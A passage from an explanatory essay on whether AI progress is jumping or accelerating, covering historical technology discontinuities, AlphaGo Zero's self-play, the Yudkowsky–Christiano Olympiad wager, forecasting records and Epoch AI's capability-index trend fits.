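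Grace reports that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* shows that the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 was still a quarter smaller, while the *Mauretania* of 1907 was two-thirds larger. Shipbuilders carried on from the old base until they caught up, so the jump was not even a level shift.

The figure of 400 years also depends on the choice of curve. Naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola fits their growth better than an exponential. The hyperbola reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. In a separate investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used the ship's length and got about 40 years. Any claim that an AI model is some number of years ahead of the trend depends on a similar choice of measure and curve, and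 that choice may account for most of the figure.

Across the whole collection, Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it makes sense, because the first version of a new technology usually leaves room for many easy improvements.

How long a faster pace lasts varies. The intensity of the brightest artificial lights rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The superconductor temperature record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it, but AI Impacts measured this only up to 1993. At that rate, superconductors would have worked at room temperature by about 2022, but none did so at ordinary pressure. The pace can also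 change without a clear jump. The printing press caused no robust discontinuity in book production, but the time production took to double fell from 104 years to 43.

### How often technologies jump

The researchers deliberately picked cases that seemed to contain jumps, so their results can't be used to estimate how common jumps are. About 32% of their trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and they regard this figure as a loose upper limit on the share for technology in general.

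Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, that leaves 4 of the 50, which he rounds to about 10%. For a technology that jumps at some point, he puts the chance of a jump in any given year at about 1%.

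For AI he raised these figures to 30% and 2%, partly because the language model GPT-3 might already have been a discontinuity. He admits that this adjustment was not principled. The base rate is also rough, since it depends on one person's reading of Wikipedia and a guess about how many cases would survive closer study. Still, if about one technology in ten makes a leap of this size without self-improvement, a leap in AI is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

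Some critics see no point in looking for a smooth trend behind a jump. They say that someone who tries hard enough can always find a measure that rose smoothly, and that outsiders are just as surprised anyway. That is a reasonable complaint from anyone who has to prepare for sudden change. It matters less for identifying a singularity, which depends on how the growth rate changes after the jump.

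### Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Computer Go is probably the closest early parallel to AI's recent gains in mathematics. People need years to become experts at Go, a computer can easily check who won, and programs overtook the best players very quickly at the end.

Computer Go improved slowly for decades. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that the climb from beginner to superhuman level took more than thirty years. By early 2016, the best programs apart from DeepMind's were strong amateurs. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. Both programs used neural networks, so progress was already speeding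 up outside DeepMind.

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. One network suggested promising moves, and the other estimated who was winning. The first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, although he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that people had thought such a victory was at least a decade away. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

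Go programs have Elo ratings, and a program rated 200 points above its opponent wins about three games in four. The ratings below come from DeepMind. GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | No GPUs or TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
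| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Crazy Stone had been one of the best programs in the world, and a gap of 1,200 points means it should beat AlphaGo Fan about once in a thousand games.

### Correcting for hardware and effort

Much of that first gap came from bigger computers. Brundage, writing just before the Lee match, examined DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. In its largest configuration, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, it played at professional strength. No earlier Go program that Brundage could find had used more than about 36 processors, though Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with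 one or two at Facebook. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by much less than the gap in headline ratings.

Extrapolating the earlier trend had also come close to predicting the result. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and expected superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so the same exercise in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected to wait about another decade, while Michael Bowling, a computer poker researcher, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage guesses that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so by that estimate AlphaGo would not have qualified.

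The gains in later versions are harder to explain away. AlphaGo Zero rates more than 1,400 points above the program that beat Lee, though it plays on a twelfth as many chips. Better design accounts for much of the difference. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the parts separately in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

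### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings, and then went round the following loop:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which lines to explore. This takes about 0.4 seconds and usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess.
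3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. The program adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts closer to the actual winners.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games. The search is now stronger, so those games are better training data.

Mathematically, the adjustment in step 4 reduces the quantity

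l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast and z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), so the first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and the search's, π. The last term penalises large values of the network's parameters, θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising particular games.

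The loop works because the program picks better moves when it looks ahead than when it relies on the network alone. Even fully trained, the network rates only 3,055 without search, so search still gives it better moves to learn from.

The first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced the version that beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some previously unknown ones more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human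 beginners learn early.

This was real self-improvement, but it did not keep accelerating. AlphaGo Zero took a day and a half to go from random moves to the level that had beaten Lee Sedol, and the next 1,400 Elo points required the larger network and the 40-day run. Elo points are not a natural unit of skill, so the exact shape of the curve means little. More importantly, nothing in the loop could have kept shortening the time between improvements, because a stronger program produced better examples but didn't play its practice games any faster.

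The speed of practice depended on DeepMind's computers. If an average game lasts 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games in three days means about 1,500 were in progress at any moment. The finished program needed the four chips in the table for a match, but training it must have taken far more.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated for years whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that this could happen.

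Yudkowsky understood Hanson to argue that no AI project could pull far ahead of the others, because progress depends on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components that many companies develop and sell. AlphaGo Zero, however, had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result, and a single company had built it from a few fairly simple parts. Yudkowsky also emphasised that in two years programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without an AI needing to redesign itself. He wrote that he had lost money betting against such rapid gains because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but he doubted that this could explain away learning in three days what had taken people centuries.

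Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He argued that most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part, so he learned very little from one capable system with a simple design. He would be more impressed by evidence that broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, are simple. He thought AI progress had been slow when averaged over all fields, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

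Hanson was right that success at Go revealed little about other work, but he seems to have underestimated how many tasks one design could handle. Language models have since taken on a great variety of tasks with broadly similar networks. However, they learned from vast amounts of human writing, so accumulated knowledge turned out to matter more than AlphaGo Zero's success had suggested. Yudkowsky's argument about speed also implies that a sudden gain is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, since better design may produce gains that look like one without recursive self-improvement.

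### Why the loop stayed inside the game

AlphaGo Zero's better Go moves made better practice games, which led to still better moves, but the moves did not help anyone write a better training algorithm or design a better chip. In Chalmers's terms, skill at Go was self-amplifying only in a narrow way, by supplying examples to a human-designed training procedure that never changed during the run. People at DeepMind had decided to stop training on human games, merge the networks and simplify the search, and they also had to think of the next step when the program stopped improving.

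Within two months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the method that could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Skill at Go did not transfer to chess, so the researchers had to supply the rules of chess and train a new network from random play.

All three games have complete rules, a board that both sides can see, and a result that a computer can easily determine. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work for structured problems such as protein folding, saving energy and the search for new materials. Success there would be more useful than winning at Go, but it would not create a feedback loop either, because predicting how a protein folds doesn't improve the training of neural networks. An intelligence explosion needs a system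 whose output goes back into AI research, such as the code that AI models now write at companies like Anthropic.

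## The Mathematical Olympiad: what forecasters expected and what happened

Few people published forecasts for computer Go before AlphaGo, but many published forecasts of AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. They gave probabilities years in advance and the results are now known, so the Olympiad is a good case for comparing how surprised people were with how abruptly AI improved.

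Contestants get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They write full proofs, which human judges mark each out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, about 8% of contestants win gold. Gold required five complete solutions in seven of the ten contests before 2025, and four in the other three. The last problem of each day is usually the hardest, and some of these are very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

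### The wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to transform the world gradually, with much visible economic change before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected abrupt change with little warning. In late 2021 they had trouble finding a near-term event they disagreed about. Most of the events that Yudkowsky thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years, might not happen for decades. Whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 was one of the few questions that would be settled soon.

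Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Christiano's estimate for gold was lower at first, but he raised it after looking through old contests and noticing how often a contestant could win gold without solving the hard problems. Of ten past contests, he thought a very impressive theorem prover could plausibly win gold in two, might just manage it in four, and would probably fail in the other four.

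Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally might then give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to update less than this, because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

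He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast and abrupt transition to powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. However, he thought the result would be weak evidence about whether people can forecast AI by extending trends, because "we have ~no trend to extrapolate". Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result would also be a poor test of his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

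Yudkowsky regarded an early Olympiad gold as a sign that the world worked as he expected. He suspected that progress in theorem proving needed a key idea as well as money, and said he could easily imagine a series of shocking headlines in 2023 followed by Olympiad gold in 2024. He also doubted that anyone could reliably predict more than about two years ahead what AI would fail to do.

### Other forecasts, also too low

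In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks. One benchmark, MATH, consisted of contest problems with short answers, and the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by the middle of 2025, but a Google model reached 50.3% in the first year. Steinhardt called this much faster than predicted in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he admitted that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and the best model got 68%. Their forecasts were more accurate for the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition.

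Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By then he was leading OpenAI's Olympiad project.

A larger forecasting tournament followed in 2022, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Across the four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

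The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to predict technological change therefore does not fully explain their low forecasts for AI.

### Gold in 2025, full marks in 2026

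In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. The systems took two to three days, far longer than human contestants get.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems. Both models scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. They worked within the normal time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Another company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

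*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects what the two larger companies disclosed. Google's model explored several possible solutions at once before answering. Google had trained it by reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI said its model used general-purpose methods, with very little work specific to the contest, and reasoned for hours without tools or internet access. Olympiad officials marked Google's proofs. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each of its proofs independently and then had to agree on the score.

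The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, because a team of students would do much better if they could all work on the same problem, submit only their best answer, and withdraw quietly if they had none. He declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand. His objections are a good reason not to rank the models against each other or against the students, but the published proofs were still correct.

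The more important doubt is about how hard the problems were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a US team coach's difficulty ratings, in which an easy problem scores about 5 and a "brutal" one 50. The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. The sixth was rated 50, and neither model found the right answer, let alone a proof. Earlier AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In 2024, AlphaProof solved one rated 40, and two months before the contest, a Google language model solved one rated 30. Some publicly available language models could also solve the problem rated 25, given several attempts.

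On this evidence, the 2025 models improved mainly in reliability. They had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five long prose proofs, which computers could not then check automatically. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and a language model a 60% chance of solving three problems. So a gold medal for AI did not greatly surprise Epoch AI, although its analyst Greg Burnham had not expected language models to become this good at proofs so soon.

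A year later the contest was too easy for the best AI models. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), each scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had a time limit for submitting solutions. Xiaohongshu said the organisers graded its solutions and allowed no human help. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42.

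### Surprise is not the same as a jump

The table shows how surprising the 2025 gold medal was to different forecasters. The last column converts each probability p into coin tosses using the formula −log₂ p, so an event with a probability of one in eight is as surprising as three heads in a row.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | As surprising as this many heads in a row |
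|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Manifold, a prediction market | Shortly before the 2025 contest | 45% | 1.2 |

The gap of one toss between Christiano and Yudkowsky is the one bit of credit in their wager.

All these people were forecasting the same event, so their forecasts differed because of what they knew and how they reasoned. A forecaster's surprise depends on how far the forecast was from the result, but people measure a discontinuity against the technology's earlier trend, so it would be just as large if everyone had predicted it.

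Most of the correction in forecasts came well before the medal. In July 2021, the median forecast for an AI gold on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2043. A year later, just after the MATH result, it was 2029, 14 years earlier. It was 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024, which was one year too late.

The contest scores don't show a jump either. The best AI results in 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, an increase of one problem each year. The even spacing is partly luck, because the problems change every year and the 2025 set was unusually easy apart from the last one. The scores also don't reflect real improvements, such as solving the problems in hours instead of days and with general systems instead of specialised ones. A medal is also a threshold, so steady progress can look like a jump when a system first earns one.

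The best candidate for a discontinuity is the MATH result of 2022, which came three years before forecasters had expected about that score. If the normal annual pace were the gain they expected in the first year, a little under 6 points, the actual gain of 43 points would equal seven or eight years of progress. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Both also rely on a forecast rather than a measured trend, because MATH was a new benchmark in 2021 and had no established trend.

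### Would a trend line have done better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. These results cover 38 questions on many subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple programs did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The results therefore don't prove that a trend line would have predicted AI's mathematical progress.

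Forecasts made after a benchmark had some history are better evidence. In mid-2022, Steinhardt predicted the following year's scores on MATH and MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he was close on both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right for two benchmarks, including one of difficult mathematics, and fairly close for two more. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because they reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

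Extrapolation probably beats expert judgment once there is a trend to extend, but in 2021 nobody had one for MATH or the Olympiad. After the 2025 gold, the mathematician David White remarked that AI was solving problems that take people about an hour and a half just when one would expect from a chart of the length of tasks AI agents can finish. Researchers first published that chart in March 2025, too late to help anyone forecasting in 2022.

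Research mathematics was even harder to forecast, since no contest or benchmark measured it well. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet that gave AI a 25% chance of writing papers at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030. In July he called Olympiad gold "immensely impressive", but said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on a problem, while good research takes months or years. One of his own recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. About a year after making the bet, he expected to lose it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, 16 months after his July comments.

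Litt knew the subject and gave sensible reasons, so his reversal suggests that AI overcame some real obstacles quickly. We can't use it to estimate how many years ahead of trend the research results were, because his 25% was a judgment not based on a series of measurements.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Yudkowsky won the wager, and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario was also close to what happened, with a surprising silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, a year later than he had imagined. But he too had put the chance of gold below 50%, so his win should favor his view over Christiano's by a factor of two at most, which is about what they had agreed beforehand.

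Christiano gave his best defence before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that his earliest and lowest estimates came from overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that he had corrected them within a week without seeing any progress in AI. That error was therefore about Olympiad problems, not the speed of AI. But he also acknowledged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The rest of the record fits his view fairly well. AI systems reached silver before gold and gold before full marks, and no model solved the hardest problem of 2025. Companies were also putting serious effort into a field they had previously neglected, and fast progress after a surge of investment is compatible with gradual change.

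The best reply from Yudkowsky's side is that the path looks smooth only in hindsight. In 2021 he complained that sceptics keep saying an achievement is many years away until shortly before it happens. Metaculus's forecast of 2043 is a good example. Anyone who planned a career or wrote laws around that date would have had much less time than they expected, however regular the scores look now. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would make a hard takeoff seem considerably more likely to him, and he can't easily take that back just because the scores turned out to be regular.

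Yudkowsky's reply is a strong argument for preparing early, but the Olympiad scores show no sign of acceleration. They could hardly show any, because the maximum score is 42.

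## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

Measures that combine many tests and have no maximum score give better evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up. Most of these show faster progress since 2024. The change came at about the time OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, previewing o1 in September 2024 and announcing o3 that December.

### The jump of late 2024

The change was obvious on three tests. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, many of which take specialists hours or days. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 70%. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o, in the table below, was OpenAI's main model before o1.

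| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3, as announced | Best by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | under 2% | under 2% (preview version) | 25% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 50% | 78% | 88% | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI (first version) | 5% | 32% | 76%, or 88% with far more computation | over 90% |

The 87% is Claude Fable 5's score in June on all but the hardest tier of problems (*AI Benchmark Report*, 2026). All three tests are now close to useless for comparing the best models, and the makers of ARC-AGI have moved to harder versions.

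The jump is hard to measure with a single number. Language models went from 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and at that pace the 71 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken 57 years. But those early scores stayed near the bottom of the scale, and programs people wrote specifically for the puzzles had already passed 50%. FrontierMath was six weeks old when OpenAI announced o3, so there was no earlier trend to compare o3's score with. On an index that combines dozens of tests, the first reasoning models were only about nine months ahead of the earlier trend.

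### More training, and more thinking per answer

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training them on more text with more computation, and the models began their answers immediately. For o1, OpenAI added a large amount of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The model learned to write out its reasoning, break a problem into steps, notice its mistakes and try a different approach.

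This made it worthwhile to spend more computation on each answer. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Olympiad team, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring program chose from 1,000.

The higher of o3's two ARC-AGI scores came from 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, which took 172 times the computation and added 12 percentage points. As with AlphaGo's first rating, the headline results partly reflect very large computers. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% on FrontierMath in independent tests.

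Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that, over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and answers took more computation. The scores alone can't show how much each change contributed to the faster trend.

### One scale for many tests

Most tests are informative for only a short time. Weak models all score close to zero and strong models all score close to 100%, so no single test can compare GPT-4 with the best models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI calculates from results on 41 tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

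score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the test.
- α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. For a single question, the formula gives the chance of a correct answer.

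The formula can compare models that have no useful test in common. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. An intermediate model scores 88% on the easy test, two units above its difficulty, and 12% on a hard test, two units below its difficulty. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, one unit above its difficulty. The intermediate model is therefore three units better than the old one, and the new model is three units better again, for a total gap of six units. Neither test alone would measure this gap well, because the new model would get nearly everything right on the easy test and the old one would get nearly everything wrong on the hard test.

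A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in a trend.

The benchmark scores determine capabilities only up to a shift and a stretch of the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so a model with a score of 150 isn't 25% more capable than one with 120. A rise of 14 points a year means little by itself, but a change from 6 points a year to 14 is supposed to mean that progress became faster.

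One number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models were better at programming than their overall capability implied and worse on a test involving images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. Anthropic has its own version of the index, built mostly on internal tests, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### Where the trend changed

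Epoch AI first dated the change to April 2024. It reported that the best score rose about 15 points a year in the two years after that date, almost twice the rate of about 8 points a year in the two years before. It extended the data back to December 2021 for this comparison, and cautioned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

A later update drops the oldest models and draws separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The table compares some leading models with both lines. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, so the table's values for later dates extend it at the same slope.

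| Model | Released | ECI | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 130 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 134 | 141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 136 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 144 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 146 | 168 |

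In September 2024 the two lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By the release of o3, the lead over the old line was about 20 months. Both figures are far below the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The change of slope has mattered much more than the jump, because at the old rate no model would have reached 174 until 2031.

April 2024 is an odd date for a change attributed to reasoning models, because the first of them came out five months later. The fitting method may explain this. If there was a sudden jump in September, a bent line without a gap has to start climbing early to pass through the later points. Extended backwards, the two lines in the table cross in February 2024, seven months before o1-mini came out. But some non-reasoning models were also improving quickly by mid-2024, so the fitting method may not fully explain the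 early date.

### Eight curves

Two straight lines may fit the past data well even if the underlying trend has a different shape. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the two-line fit with seven alternatives, including a hyperbolic "singularity" curve.

| Curve | Formula (t is time) | What happens if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Progress stays steady |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | a + bt for each | A jump, then a new steady pace |
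| A line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b changing once | A new steady pace without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | The pace doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite on date t₀ |

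The researchers tried all eight on four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, and the second was the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon itself is growing exponentially. They built the third measure from several sets of mathematics problems. The fourth was WeirdML, a test in which a model writes machine-learning programs for unusual data.

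A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with later models. It then added the next model to the fit, made new forecasts, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the forecasts' typical error (the root mean square) over the following six months, a period chosen beforehand.

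They also checked that the ranking didn't depend on a few models or on how often companies release them. They repeated the comparison with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They then dropped observations in turn to see whether a different curve would have ranked first.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump (a level shift) and a slope two to three times as steep as that of the other models (a slope change), neither of which implies a singularity.

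The WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up.

The two lines had only a small advantage. On each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the growth rate precisely. The two lines also benefit from hindsight, because fitting them requires sorting the models into two groups, and in early 2024 nobody could have known that reasoning models would need their own line.

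A rough calculation shows how little the data constrain a hyperbola. A hyperbola that passes exactly through the scores of GPT-4, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 becomes infinite in April 2029. It also gives 174 for November 2026, which is what Claude Fable 5.2 scored. Replacing o1-mini with o1, which came out only three months later, moves the 2029 date to late 2033 and lowers the November figure to 170. A hyperbola can pass through almost any three points that curve upward, so the match with Fable 5.2 proves very little.

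The straight line for reasoning models gave 168 for that month, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range, about five months ahead of the line. The best models had been behind the line that summer. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162 in June, and no model had beaten it by the end of August, when the line had reached 165. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call Fable 5.2's score notable but "just one data point". A run of scores this far above the line would be much better evidence that the pace is rising again.

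### Did only checkable work speed up?

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that companies have targeted these areas because their tasks are verifiable, and that other work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML did not accelerate, even though a computer can check its answers too, so perhaps faster progress also requires that a task resemble what the models were trained on.

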